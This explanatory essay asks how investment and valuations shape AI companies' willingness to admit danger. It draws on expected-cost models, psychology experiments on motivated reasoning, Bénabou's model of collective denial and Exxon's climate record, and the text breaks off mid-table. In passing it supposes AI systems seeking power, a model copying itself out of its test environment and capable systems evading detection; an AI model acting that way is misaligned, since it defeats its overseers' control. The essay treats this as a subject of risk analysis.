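# How AI investment and company valuations affect willingness to admit that AI is dangerous

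## What a company loses by admitting that its AI is dangerous

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the most capable AI systems. They sell access to their current systems and spend heavily on training stronger ones. Much of what investors pay for a share in a company like OpenAI or Anthropic is a bet on profits from systems that nobody has built yet. The companies also run many of the tests that would reveal a dangerous system. A bad enough result would be a reason to stop training, but stopping would cost the owners and staff a great deal of money.

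Many people suspect that the more someone stands to lose from a restriction on AI, the less likely they are to believe evidence of danger, tell outsiders about it, or act on it. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) makes an early version of this claim. It argues that people whose careers, funding and stock options depend on unobstructed AI development will find it very hard to accept that their product may be unsafe, and compares them to oil companies that dismissed public worry about the climate.

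By September 2026 the sums were much larger. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs forecast of more than $7 trillion in AI spending over five years, and reports critics' view that incentives on this scale will always outweigh safety. OpenAI and Anthropic were then preparing to sell shares to the public, and Mills points to the pressure on both to keep producing better models to justify their valuations (what investors judge a whole company to be worth). The article also gives the opposing view that the threat of civil or criminal liability is itself a reason to make AI safe. The size of an incentive also doesn't prove that anyone gave in to it.

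### Why it matters whether companies accept the evidence

Arguments about catastrophic AI risk often depend on whether society would notice a problem and fix it in time. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), a philosophical report on AI systems that seek power in ways their makers did not intend, calls this "correction". People often hope that weak systems will misbehave first, in survivable ways, and that these warning shots will prompt a proper response.

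The report finds this too optimistic, because developers who recognise a problem may still not solve it. They might train away the visible misbehaviour and leave its cause in place, and more capable systems might get better at avoiding detection. Some developers might also understand the danger and carry on for profit or competitive advantage, which would put pressure on the cautious ones to follow. But the report doesn't treat failure as inevitable. Nuclear accidents contributed to a large reduction in the use of nuclear power in countries like the United States, and humanity has so far avoided human cloning, although a naive reading of the incentives would have predicted neither outcome.

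*AI Survival Stories*, by Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne, lists four ways humanity might survive. A scientific barrier might stop progress in AI, the world might ban the research, powerful systems might have harmless goals, or people might reliably detect and disable the harmful ones. A ban needs worldwide agreement, even though every party has an interest in the benefits of advanced AI. Both banning research and disabling dangerous systems also depend on people in charge accepting bad news while there is still time to act on it. Financial pressure could therefore do serious harm just by delaying that acceptance, perhaps by only some months if AI is improving quickly.

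### Believing, stating and acting

Acknowledging danger involves three separate steps: believing the evidence, telling outsiders about it, and acting on it even if that hurts the business. Suppose a company's engineers find that a new model tries to copy itself out of its test environment. The executives might decide the test was faulty, believe the result but keep it quiet, or publish it and release the model anyway.

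Money would have different effects on whether a company believes its AI is dangerous, whether it says so, and whether it acts. Believing it doesn't by itself cost the company anything, so if money gets in the way of belief, it does so by making people judge unwelcome evidence more harshly than welcome evidence. Disclosing the danger can bring legal or reputational consequences. Participants at the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) worried that, without protection from these consequences, developers, evaluators and even government bodies may have strong reasons to suppress information about a risk. Acting on the danger costs revenue. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a firm that delays a release for further testing risks losing market share to less cautious firms.

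A company can hold back a model without saying why, so its silence is weak evidence that its executives see no danger. When Anthropic announced in April 2026 that an unreleased model had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software, OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing", according to *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026). Whether or not that was fair, a public warning can also serve as an advertisement, so it is weak evidence that a company would accept a loss.

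### Money spent, money owed and money expected

A company's financial exposure is the amount it would lose from restrictions on AI development. Headlines about AI spending are a poor guide to this amount because they combine money already spent with money that a decision could still affect.

ACCA's *Relevant costs*, a guide from a professional body for accountants, counts a cost as relevant to a decision only if the decision would change the amounts on the company's bank statement. Money that a company spent on a data centre last year is a sunk cost and doesn't count, because no choice made today will bring it back. A write-down of the data centre's value in the accounts doesn't count either, since no cash moves. People do let past spending influence them psychologically, but it gives them no reason to continue.

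AI companies sign purchase commitments, which are contracts to buy computing capacity in future years, and they often have to pay whether or not they use it. ACCA treats unavoidable payments like sunk costs, because the company pays them whatever it decides. But a halt to training changes what the company gets for the money. Suppose computing capacity costs 30 and the company expects to earn 430 by using it, for a profit of 400. If a halt leaves the capacity idle, the company loses the 430 in revenue and still owes the 30. It is worse off by 430, which is the lost profit of 400 plus the 30 it pays for unused capacity. Adding the 30 to the lost revenue of 430 would count it twice. A purchase commitment therefore adds to the loss from a halt when it leaves the company with idle capacity, and it adds less if the company can cancel the contract or resell the capacity.

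Expected profit belongs in the total, even though it exists only in forecasts and may look like the least solid of the three. The Open University teaches that the question to ask is how a cash flow will change as a result of the decision, and a halt would change future profits a lot. If investors value a company mainly for its prospects, those profits are probably most of what it stands to lose. But if a system really is too dangerous to sell, some of the forecast profit was never going to arrive, so part of the apparent loss from admitting the danger only corrects a mistake in the company's valuation.

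### The price of an admission

These pieces give a rough formula for what an admission costs a company's owners:

**expected cost = rise in the chance of a restriction × (value lost under the restriction + payments for idle capacity)**

Suppose a hypothetical company worth 1,000, in any unit, finds evidence that one of its systems is dangerous. If it says nothing, there is a 5% chance that a government will halt its frontier training (the training of models more capable than any that exist). If it admits the danger, the chance is 35%. A halt would cost the company 400 in lost value and 30 in payments for idle capacity. Admitting the danger raises the chance of a halt by 30 percentage points, so its expected cost is 0.30 × 430, or 129.

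The admission also makes an accident less likely. Suppose that it cuts the chance by one percentage point, and that the accident would do 50,000 of harm. Society gains 500 in expectation. The company gains only 10, which is one per cent of the 1,000 it can lose before it is bankrupt. The owners' loss of 129 is therefore much larger than their gain but smaller than society's, though a fuller sum would also subtract whatever customers lose when the training stops. On these numbers, society comes out ahead if the admission cuts the chance of an accident by just over a quarter of a percentage point, while the owners come out ahead only if it cuts the chance by more than 12.9 points.

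Lawyers call a firm "judgment-proof" when it lacks the assets to pay for the harm it might do. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, explains that such a firm takes too little care, and cites studies of environmental liability that found strong evidence of the effect. For a firm with considerable assets, the problem arises only with very large accidents. (Trout works for a company called the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, and so has a stake of a kind in insurance as a remedy.)

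Under this formula, a higher valuation doesn't necessarily make a company less honest. If the company's worth doubles to 2,000 and the value lost in a halt doubles to 800, the admission costs 249. The owners' gain from avoiding an accident also doubles, from 10 to 20, because they have more to lose. The gap between cost and benefit widens, but their ratio barely changes. Both the gap and the ratio grow if the company stays at 1,000 but more of that value depends on unrestricted training. If a halt would then destroy 800, the admission again costs 249, but the benefit is still 10. How much a valuation depends on continued training may therefore matter more than its size.

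The first term of the formula, the *rise* in the chance of a halt, matters as much as the money. If outside testers were likely to find the same evidence, the chance of a halt might be 33% even without an admission. Admitting the danger would then add only two percentage points and cost the owners 8.6. That is less than the 10 they would gain, provided that the company's earlier warning still reduced the risk by the same amount.

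### What the example leaves out

Unlike the invented executives, who know all the probabilities, real ones have to guess, and people with money at stake may guess in their own favour. Trout lists overconfident, optimistic founders among the distortions in the AI industry. Bias about accidents makes little difference to the owners' calculation. An owner who wrongly thinks the admission would prevent no accidents drops a benefit of 10 from a calculation that was already heavily negative. Bias matters more in an executive who would have accepted a loss for the public's sake but now sees no need to.

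The prospect of paying damages gives a company a reason to prevent accidents, but only up to the limit of its assets, and that reason is weaker still if the company expects a government bailout. Trout favours compulsory insurance against catastrophes, which would turn a distant loss that the company might never pay into a premium that it pays every year. Liability can also discourage a company from admitting danger, because an admission can give evidence to people who sue. The workshop participants suggested safe-harbour rules to protect those who disclose.

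The effect of an admission on a company's reputation is also hard to predict. It might frighten customers away or, as the remark about marketing implies, impress them. AI companies also share a reputation as an industry. A serious accident at one would hurt the others, much as the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant hurt nuclear power, and each company has an incentive to let its competitors pay to protect that shared reputation.

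Leaving out rivals is a bigger omission, because they can take the customers of a company that stops and continue creating the danger. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three labs competing to be the first to reach very advanced AI. Each lab considers only its own share of the hazard that its speed adds. Labs that race get through the dangerous period in 18 months, compared with 69 months under a common rule on research. Gan assumes, for illustration, a 75% chance of catastrophe under racing; under the common rule, the chance is 4.1%. When a single lab slows down, its rivals slow only part of the way, so the industry gets only part of the benefit. A lab that halts alone may pay the full 129 and reduce the chance of catastrophe by much less than one percentage point.

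In Ding's model, a warning can also speed up a rival. Publishing proof of a dangerous capability helps defenders, for example by letting them patch software, but it also hints to a competitor that the lab is ahead. Unless someone rewards the lab for publishing, its return is the reduction in accident risk multiplied by its own loss from an accident, as with the 10 in the example above. The lab weighs this return against the cost of verifying the finding and the expected damage from a faster rival. Labs with a valuable lead have more to lose, so they withhold more often. In Ding's numerical illustration, where an outside reward supplies most of the return, 18% of advanced labs with proof of danger publish it, compared with 28% of other labs with proof. Without the reward, Ding's formula gives about 3% and 5%.

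Those percentages, like the 129, are made up, but the model still points to some remedies. Rewarding labs for warnings produces more of them, but large rewards also cause so much racing that the risk ends up higher than with no warnings at all. A confidential channel to defenders works better in the illustration. It raises reporting among the advanced labs from 18% to 31%, because they can warn the people who need to know without alerting the competitor.

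Last, the owners might die in the accident. The 1,000 is a limit on what the company can lose, and its owners could lose far more than that. In the example they would need to put a value of 11,900 on their own survival, on top of the company, before a one-point cut in the risk made the admission worthwhile. Plenty of people would put it higher. This seems to me the most natural objection to the whole idea that

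 money could keep owners quiet about a lethal danger.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the threat of catastrophe does not deter companies in a race. If a catastrophe would ruin every competitor, whoever caused it, a company faces the same ruin whether it deploys its system or waits for a rival to deploy one. The size of the ruin therefore does not affect the choice, which depends only on the prize for arriving first. In Tan's model, even smaller disasters along the way do not slow the race. Laboratory evidence weakly supports this argument. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants often chose unsafe development even in the treatment with the highest private risk, although their lives were not at stake.

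Tan's result depends on strong assumptions, above all that the runner-up gets almost nothing and that waiting does nothing to reduce the danger. Tan cites a rival model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which competitors who have not yet started racing can reach a stable state of restraint, as long as the harm from a catastrophe outweighs the advantage of going first. The lab in Ding's model also has a selfish reason to speak, because its warning brings in defenders who make the shared accident less likely. An owner's fear of death is a reason to admit the danger only to the extent that the admission would change the outcome, which depends largely on how rivals and governments respond.

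## Studies of how money at stake changes judgement, 1976 to today

Executives who judge unwelcome evidence too harshly may sincerely believe their own conclusions. Psychologists call this bias motivated reasoning. Since the 1970s, psychologists and economists have looked for it in students, bargainers, voters and bankers.

### Money already spent

In 1976 the psychologist Barry Staw asked about 240 business school students to imagine running the finances of a company in decline. Some chose which of two product lines should receive extra money, and the rest read that somebody else had chosen. All then saw five years of results and divided a further $20 million between the two. People gave a failing product line far more money when they had picked it themselves, a pattern that became known as escalation of commitment.

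Staw's result has a poor record in later tests. Michał Białek, Michał Węgrzyn and Ethan Meyers, in the *Economics and Business Review* (2021), put the same scenario to 365 Polish speakers, most of them under 27. Participants gave more money to whichever product line was doing better, regardless of who had made the first choice. The sample was about 50% larger than Staw's and probably large enough to detect even a fairly small effect. But Staw had asked the students who made the first choice to write a short justification of it, and the new study left out this step. If people become committed by defending a decision, the omission may have removed the cause of the effect, which could still apply to executives because they defend their decisions all the time.

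Other attempts to reproduce Staw's finding have had mixed results. Singer and Singer (1986) used only Staw's harshest condition, in which a participant's own choice had failed, and saw no escalation. Some participants cut the funding and others divided the money about evenly. Białek and colleagues list one study that found the effect in simulated management decisions, another that found none in a marketing setting, and a third that found it among German participants but not Chinese ones. FORRT's public atlas of replications records a mixed result from 2022 in its entry *Knee-deep in the big muddy*. The preregistered *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) found partial support for Staw.

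*Escalating commitment to a failing course of action* (Martens and Orzen, 2021) used the standard methods of experimental economics. Participants reacted differently to bad news when they had made the investment themselves and the news came with a financial loss. So people probably do escalate their commitment to failing investments, but only under some conditions, and responsibility for a loss may be one of them.

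Sunk costs can also influence people who feel no need to defend a decision. For *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, Arkes and Blumer (1985) arranged for a university theatre to sell season tickets at the full price of $15 or at a discount of $2 or $7, chosen at random for each buyer. In the final sample of 54 people, those who had paid full price used an average of 4.1 tickets over the first five plays, compared with 3.3 in each discount group. Over the last five plays, the groups didn't differ significantly. Even the early difference is statistically fragile, because it is significant only in a one-tailed test, which looks for an effect only in the predicted direction.

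Arkes and Blumer's best-known result comes from a questionnaire. Students imagined that they ran an airline company that had spent $10 million developing a plane invisible to radar. The project was 90% complete when a competitor began selling a better plane. Of 48 students, 41 chose to spend the rest of the money to finish. When the company had spent nothing yet, only 10 of 60 chose to start. In a follow-up, students who had already "spent" the money put the plane's chance of financial success at 41 out of 100, compared with 34 among the others. This gap in beliefs was small compared with the gap in spending decisions, and Arkes and Blumer could not tell whether the optimism caused the decision or followed from it. Economics students who had studied sunk costs that semester did no better than psychology students on a similar question about ski trips.

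The plane story doesn't isolate the effect of past spending, because people may reasonably think a nearly finished project is more likely to work than a new one. *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect* (Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell, 2020) avoided this problem by having participants work to earn a lottery ticket, then letting them swap it for one that was plainly better. Even so, 23% kept the worse ticket. About a third of the effect came from people's general tendency to overvalue what they own. However, Białek and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment in which participants honoured sunk costs in imaginary scenarios but did the reverse when they made actual choices.

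People who spend money on a project may also hope to influence other people's judgement. Arkes and Blumer quote a nuclear industry executive who wanted to start building more plants before opponents noticed. The executive said that once enough steel and concrete was in the ground, "no one in their right mind will stop us". Part of that reasoning is sound, since finishing a half-built plant costs less than building a new one. The rest relies on a government's reluctance to see money wasted, including money it did not spend.

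### Money still to be won

Executives and shareholders of an AI company with fast-growing sales stand to gain if the evidence of danger turns out to be wrong, but they have no losing project to rescue. A different group of experiments comes closer to their situation.

*Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews experiments in which researchers randomly assigned participants to act as plaintiff or defendant in a legal dispute and gave both sides the same case materials. Each side tended to think that a fair settlement was one that favoured itself, and this bias made negotiations more likely to fail. It arose because people weighed the information selectively. Since the roles were random and the materials identical, earlier opinions and private knowledge can't explain the disagreement. Bluffing, which can also make negotiations fail, wouldn't explain why bargainers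 reached more settlements once the experimenters had corrected their bias. Babcock and Loewenstein report a similar bias among real negotiators for teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania.

Fairness is partly a matter of opinion, but whether an AI system will escape its operators' control is a question of fact. *Groupthink* (Bénabou, 2013) describes several experiments on factual beliefs. In one, by Mayraz, participants learned whether they would buy or sell at a future price, then predicted that price. They earned money for accuracy, but their predictions still varied with what they stood to gain. In two others, people who received objective information about their IQ ranking adjusted their beliefs too little after bad news and more accurately after good news. The bias vanished when the ranking was random and so unrelated to them.

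A study of mutual funds by Choi and Lou found something similar among professionals. Managers who had beaten the market traded more boldly the next year, but those who had fallen behind it did not become correspondingly more cautious. This overconfidence hurt their funds' later results. A year of luck, good or bad, is weak evidence of skill, but the managers responded more strongly to good luck.

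Unlike the researchers in these experiments, Jha and Shayo (2019), in *Valuing Peace*, gave people property and then tracked their politics. Before the 2015 Israeli election, they gave randomly chosen likely voters Israeli and Palestinian financial assets and rewarded them for trading actively for up to seven weeks. According to an earlier version of the paper, the initial amounts and the dates for selling were also random. Although the participants received no political messages, they shifted their votes towards parties more supportive of the peace process and became less opposed to concessions.

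Jha and Shayo rule out a direct financial motive for the votes. A single vote won't move a share price, so the new owners had little to gain by voting against their convictions. The assets seem to have changed what they thought. Following the market may have taught them something true about the costs of conflict, so the change wasn't necessarily a distortion. The owners also became keener to avoid a danger, which doesn't fit the assumption that ownership makes people complacent. Someone with shares across the whole economy might likewise want more caution about AI, because a catastrophe would damage everything they own, though a person whose wealth is all in one AI company has more to fear from a halt to training.

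### What mortgage managers did with their own houses

A company that plays down a danger may be hiding what it knows, or it may have convinced itself that the danger is small. Outsiders can rarely tell which. After the American housing crash of 2007–2009, many people assumed that bankers had foreseen it and kept selling mortgage securities (investments that pay out from bundles of home loans) for the fees. *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) tested this assumption on the premise that bankers who foresaw a crash would have tried to protect their own money, much of which was in their homes.

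The researchers took names from the public attendance list of the industry's largest conference in 2006. They chose middle-ranking people who bought, sold and priced mortgage securities, and traced their home purchases and sales through public records. They compared them with two groups that had no special knowledge of housing: lawyers who did not specialise in property, and financial analysts who covered large companies outside homebuilding. Many of the analysts worked for similar firms to the mortgage group, and so had probably received similar bonuses.

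Cheng and colleagues first looked for managers who had sold their homes or moved somewhere cheaper between 2004 and 2006. Selling a family home is a lot of trouble, and even someone who expects a crash may not know when it will come, so they also checked whether managers had at least avoided buying more property. They found little evidence of either. The managers increased their exposure to housing during the boom, mainly by buying second homes and trading up to more expensive ones. Their property portfolios did significantly worse than those of the comparison groups, and managers at firms whose own shares did badly in the crisis lost especially heavily.

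So most of the managers probably believed in the housing market. Cheng and colleagues qualify this conclusion. The managers were not themselves risky borrowers, so their houses are weak evidence of what they thought of the riskiest loans. Some may have hedged by betting against housing shares. A perfectly rational person with the same information might also have missed the bubble. Selection is another problem, because people already optimistic about housing may have been more likely to go into the mortgage business.

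A 2012 draft by Cheng, Raina and Xiong compares the managers with property lawyers, who also knew the housing market well but worked outside the securities business. The lawyers did better with their own homes, so at least some informed people were more careful. This fits the idea that the managers' stake in the boom affected their judgement, though the two groups also differ in other ways.

The house purchases don't prove that the industry was honest, since lawsuits have uncovered emails in which people who created mortgage securities called them garbage. Someone can know that a security is bad, hide this from the buyer, and still sincerely believe that house prices will keep rising. Bénabou cites a study by Foote and colleagues of banks that kept large amounts of these securities on their own books. The banks' analysts understood fairly well how a fall in house prices would affect the securities,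 but they thought a fall was very unlikely, even after prices had started to drop across the country.

AI developers could be in the same position. A developer could publish a detailed account of how its systems might cause a disaster and still greatly underestimate the probability. Staff could conceal an embarrassing test result while honestly believing that the next model will be safe. Whistleblower protection helps when an employee knows about a danger the company is hiding, but it does little when everyone inside has made the same mistake. In that case, the company needs people with no stake in the answer to examine the evidence.

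### How denial can spread between firms

The studies so far concern bias in individuals. In a company, colleagues might correct one another's bias or make it worse. Bénabou, an economist at Princeton, built a mathematical model to work out which will happen.

In the model, several people or firms take part in a venture of uncertain value and all receive the same news about it. Each then decides whether to invest. A firm's eventual profit is

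**profit = θ × [α × own investment + (1 − α) × average investment by the others]**

Here θ (theta) is the venture's value, which is high after good news and low or negative after bad news. The number α (alpha) is the weight on the firm's own decision, so 1 − α is how much the firm depends on everyone else. Investing also has an immediate cost.

Bénabou adds one psychological assumption, that people enjoy looking forward to success and suffer from dread. When bad news arrives, they can accept it and stop investing, or they can explain it away or forget it. Denial keeps their hopes up, but they go on investing in something that will probably lose money, which makes their eventual loss larger.

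Suppose two firms in the same market are deciding whether to build a new kind of product. After good news, each firm that builds adds 20 to the eventual profit of both firms, because it helps create a market they share. After bad news, each firm that builds takes 20 from both, perhaps because it raises the risk of an accident that would ruin the market for everyone. Building costs 4. Each firm feels hope or dread equal to half the profit or loss it expects. For simplicity, a firm in denial is certain that the news was good, so it expects a profit of 40 when both firms build.

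When the bad news arrives, if the rival accepts it and doesn't build, a firm that also accepts it ends up with 0. A firm that ignores it gains 20 from hope, spends 4 on building and later loses 20, for a total of −4, so accepting the news is better.

If the rival ignores the news and builds, the first firm will lose 20 whatever it does. If the first firm accepts the news, it also suffers 10 of dread while it waits, for a total of −30. If it ignores the news too, it gets the 20 of hope, spends 4 and later loses 40 in all, for a total of −24, so denial is now better by 6.

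| | Rival accepts the bad news | Rival ignores the bad news |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm accepts it** | 0 | −30 |
| **Firm ignores it** | −4 | −24 |

So the same two firms with the same news can settle into either of two patterns. Either both face the facts and lose nothing, or both are in denial and each loses 44 in money, or 24 after counting the pleasure of false hope. Neither would gain by being the only one to face the facts.

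Denial spreads here because the rival's mistake hurts the first firm, which makes the truth more unpleasant and ignoring it more tempting. Bénabou calls this "Mutually Assured Delusion". If the rival's overoptimism helped the first firm, for instance because the rival paid for research that both could use, the truth would be easier to bear, and one firm's denial would tend to make the other's less likely. AI companies could face both effects. A rival's reckless training run might cause an accident that harms everyone, but it might also produce useful techniques, or fail and leave the rival's customers looking for another supplier.

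The result also depends on how much hope and dread count relative to money. In the example, they count for half as much. Each firm's choice depends on its rival's only if this weight is between 0.4 and 0.6. Below 0.4, neither firm would deny the news, whatever the other did, and above 0.6, both would. Nobody has measured this weight for the executives of AI companies, and a company's dread presumably depends on who runs it.

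Bénabou extends the model in ways that bring it closer to the AI industry. Inside an organisation, a manager's decisions usually affect the staff more than theirs affect the manager. Staff therefore have more reason to share the manager's delusions than the manager has to share theirs, so both realism and denial spread from the top down. In another version, people choose whether to find out the truth, as a company could avoid an unwelcome result by not running a test. Ignorance can then spread in much the same way, when one person's decision not to know puts others at greater risk.

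A third version deals with assets that are hard to sell quickly, such as shares in start-ups. Investors who ignore bad news and keep buying make the eventual crash deeper. This gives others a reason to stop buying, but it also increases the loss they would have to admit on what they already own. If their existing holdings are large enough, the second effect outweighs the first and everybody prefers to keep ignoring the bad news. Here financial exposure causes denial directly. Past purchases matter because the investors still own the assets, so bad news means they are less wealthy than they thought, whereas in the sunk-cost experiments past spending matters because people wish to avoid waste.

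The model supports protecting dissent before bad news arrives. Once it has arrived, everyone in a group may agree that they would rather not hear from the person who brought it, even though they would have been better off with rules made earlier, such as protection for whistleblowers or a standing devil's advocate. When Bénabou wrote, nobody had formally studied motivated thinking across a whole firm or market. The support came from experiments on individuals and from case studies of disasters such as the collapse of Enron and the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia*. People choose those cases because they ended badly, so it is hard to know how often groups in the same situation acknowledged the facts.

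### What carries over to AI companies

Small stakes are the most obvious weakness of the laboratory work, but they may not be the most serious. Students have little reason to think hard about an imaginary plane, while a founder with billions at risk can pay for expert advice. But the mortgage managers had good reason to think hard about their houses, and their choices still turned out worse than other people's. Large stakes make accuracy more valuable but also make bad news more painful, and these studies don't show which effect is stronger when the sum is the value of an AI company.

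The same goes for the reliance on students. The fund managers and the negotiators in Pennsylvania were biased despite their experience. Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester recently tested escalation on innovation managers, whose job is to decide which new products to continue. A manager's next decision depended on whether their previous mistake had been to persist with a failing project or to abandon a promising one too soon. Leaders of an AI company who regret a past delay could therefore judge the next safety problem differently from leaders who regret a past release.

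Findings about individuals are harder to apply to boards. A board can replace the person who made the original decision with someone who has less to defend, and it can hire outsiders to check the evidence. But board members who own shares in the company have a stake in the same answer, and Bénabou's model gives a reason why having several such people decide together might not help. Founder-led companies may also go a long time without a successor who is free to call the original plan a mistake.

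In the escalation experiments, the bad news was that the project was losing money, whereas an AI company may receive evidence of danger while its revenue is growing quickly. Research on failing projects therefore applies better to an investor in a half-empty data centre than to a profitable developer. The studies of bargaining and prediction fit the developer better because their participants wanted one particular answer, but those participants soon found out whether they had been right. A company that wrongly dismisses a small chance of catastrophe may go for years without any sign of its mistake, and each successful release will look like further proof that the critics were wrong.

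Because people choose where to work and what to invest in, money wouldn't necessarily be the cause if a survey found that employees or shareholders of AI companies worried less than the public about AI. People who were already relaxed about AI might have been readier to join and invest. Some staff joined because they were worried, which could hide a real effect of money. Jha and Shayo's method would avoid these problems. Researchers could give randomly chosen people shares in an AI company, give others shares in something unrelated, and ask both groups to judge the same safety report.

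## Oil and coal companies facing climate evidence, 1977 to 2026

People who compare AI companies to oil companies usually have Exxon in mind. In July 1977 James Black, one of Exxon's scientists, showed its management committee a graph projecting that carbon dioxide from fossil fuels would make the Earth hotter than at any time in at least 150,000 years. Exxon later funded serious climate research, while its executives told the public that nobody could predict the climate reliably. Journalists obtained many of its internal papers in 2015, so historians can now compare what the company's experts found with what its leaders said.

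### What Exxon's scientists projected

*Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) compares the company's forecasts with the temperatures that followed. It covers 32 internal documents and 72 peer-reviewed papers by company scientists. Twelve of these, dated 1977 to 2003, contain a total of 16 projections of global temperature. Exxon's scientists built or ran the models behind 12 of the projections, usually with academic partners, and took the other four from outside research.

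The researchers digitized the printed graphs and compared the projections with observed temperatures in two ways. In the simpler test, they compared warming per decade. In the other, they compared warming relative to the change in the atmosphere's heat-trapping effect, so that a wrong guess about how much fuel people would burn didn't count against a model with the right physics. A projection passed if its difference from the observations was within the margin of statistical error.

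Ten of the 16 projections passed the first test and 12 passed the second. If each graph or table counts only once, however many scenarios it shows, 10 of 12 passed the first test and 9 passed the second. The widely quoted range of 63% to 83% is the span of these pass rates. On average, the company's scientists expected 0.20°C of warming per decade, compared with 0.19°C in 18 forecasts by academic and government scientists.

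Supran and colleagues also scored each projection by how much it improved on a forecast of no warming, with 100% meaning a perfect match. Exxon's own models averaged 72% on the first test and 75% on the second. The forecasts NASA scientist James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored between 38% and 66% on the first test.

The pass rates depend partly on how the forecasts were presented, because wide error bars make a forecast more likely to pass. But the main conclusion doesn't depend on those rates. The uncertainty in the company's projections was about ±21%, close to the ±16% academics reported, and the projected range excluded zero human-caused warming. Company scientists also expected the human effect to become detectable around the year 2000, give or take five years. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations' climate science body, announced in 1995 that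 it had detected the effect.

### What the company told the public

In 1988 an internal Exxon memo proposed that the company "emphasize the uncertainty in scientific conclusions" about the greenhouse effect. Lee Raymond, the chief executive, wrote in 2000 that the science was too weak to support reasonable predictions. His successor, Rex Tillerson, called climate models "not competent" in 2013. In 2015 he said the models weren't good enough to show how the effects of 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide would differ from those of 450, though Exxon's 1982 projection had put the difference in warming at 1.3°C.

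*Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)* (Supran and Oreskes, 2017) covered 187 documents. About 80% of the internal papers and 83% of the peer-reviewed ones that took a position accepted that climate change was real and caused by humans. Only 12% of the company's paid opinion pieces in the *New York Times* did so, and 81% expressed doubt. Exxon's vice president Vijay Swarup criticised the study in *Comment on 'Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)'* (2020). One of the company's objections was that many of the opinion pieces came from Mobil, which was separate from Exxon until the two merged in 1999. That objection doesn't apply to Tillerson's remarks or to what Raymond wrote in 2000.

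*Exxon scientists knew almost exactly how bad climate change would be* (Borenstein and Bussewitz, 2023) reports Exxon's reply to the 2023 findings, which was that its understanding had developed along with everyone else's. A spokesman said that critics had recast well-intended internal policy debates as a disinformation campaign, and pointed to more than 50 peer-reviewed publications. The first claim is hardly in dispute, since Supran and colleagues also conclude that Exxon knew about as much as other scientists did. The publications count in the company's favour, as five of the 12 documents with projections were published papers. Exxon therefore wasn't hiding the science from scientists, but it told newspaper readers and shareholders something different.

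The researchers aren't neutral. Supran and Oreskes have advised on lawsuits against oil companies and supported campaigns for investors to sell shares in those companies. Supran and colleagues also received a grant from the Rockefeller Family Fund, a charity that has paid for investigations of Exxon. Still, anyone can check the graphs against measured temperatures.

Unlike the mortgage managers who bought second homes just before the crash, Exxon's scientists reached an unwelcome conclusion, and their briefings reached management. If money distorted anyone's beliefs, it was probably those of executives, who could read the briefings and still persuade themselves that the question was open. The documents can't establish what Raymond privately thought, but they do show that good research inside a company, even when it circulates widely among managers, doesn't guarantee honest public statements.

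### What the courts asked

New York's attorney general sued Exxon in 2018 for misleading investors and sought up to $1.6 billion, according to *New York AG’s Martin Act Claims Fail in ExxonMobil Case* (2019), a note by the law firm Cahill. The suit, the first climate fraud case to reach trial, concerned what Exxon said between 2013 and 2016 about the cost of future climate rules, not about temperature forecasts.

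Exxon told investors that it assumed in its forecasts that governments would make carbon emissions more expensive, adding about $80 a ton in rich countries by 2040. The state alleged that the company used lower figures when it evaluated individual projects, such as oil sands in Alberta. Exxon replied that it used two separate measures, one to estimate how climate policy would reduce world demand for oil, and so its price, and the other to estimate what a given project would pay for its own emissions. For the second measure, planners in Alberta used the local tax in force.

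Justice Barry Ostrager (2019), in *People v Exxon Mobil Corp*, accepted this and ruled for the company. He found that no reasonable investor would have made decisions based on speculative costs 20 or 30 years away. He also saw no evidence that Exxon's two 2014 reports on the subject had affected the market when they came out. The state had already dropped its two claims of deliberate fraud. Schwartz (2019), in *New York Loses Climate Change Fraud Case Against Exxon Mobil*, quotes the company as saying it had given investors accurate information.

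The ruling clears Exxon of the charge it faced, but it has little bearing on the decades of public doubt, and Ostrager wrote that he did not intend to absolve the company of responsibility for contributing to climate change. A misstatement breaks this law only if it would matter to a reasonable investor, so a company can talk more freely about a distant danger when investors care less about it.

New York also investigated Peabody Energy, the largest American coal producer, which fared worse. Peabody had told investors that it couldn't predict how climate rules would affect its business, but the attorney general found that it had obtained such predictions. In one, a carbon tax of $20 a ton cut American power plants' demand for coal by 38% to 53%. In a 2015 settlement, Peabody agreed to change its disclosures without admitting or denying the findings. Its own files contradicted a specific statement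 it had made, which is much easier to prove than a misleading general impression.

### From a carbon budget to unburnable reserves

A stranded asset is one that loses most of its value early, for instance because a new law makes it unusable. The idea that this might happen to most of the world's fossil fuels came from climate physics. Carbon dioxide stays in the air so long that eventual warming depends mainly on how much people emit in total, and much less on when. A temperature limit therefore implies a fixed "carbon budget".

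In 2009 two papers in *Nature*, one by Malte Meinshausen and colleagues and the other by Myles Allen and colleagues, estimated this budget. According to PRI, a UN-supported investors' network, both concluded that the world could use less than half of its existing oil, gas and coal reserves if it was to limit warming to 2°C. Meinshausen's group calculated that emitting 1,440 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide between 2000 and 2050 would give an even chance of staying below 2°C; a better chance required a smaller budget.

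Carbon Tracker, a think tank in London, turned this into a warning for investors in its 2011 report *Unburnable Carbon*. The calculation is short:

**usable share of reserves = (budget − emissions so far) ÷ carbon dioxide in the reserves**

Carbon Tracker chose a carbon budget with a 20% chance of exceeding 2°C. The right-hand column below shows the same calculation using Meinshausen's budget for a 50% chance.

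| Billion tonnes of carbon dioxide | 20% chance of exceeding 2°C | 50% chance of exceeding 2°C |
|---|---|---|
| Budget, 2000 to 2050 | 886 | 1,440 |
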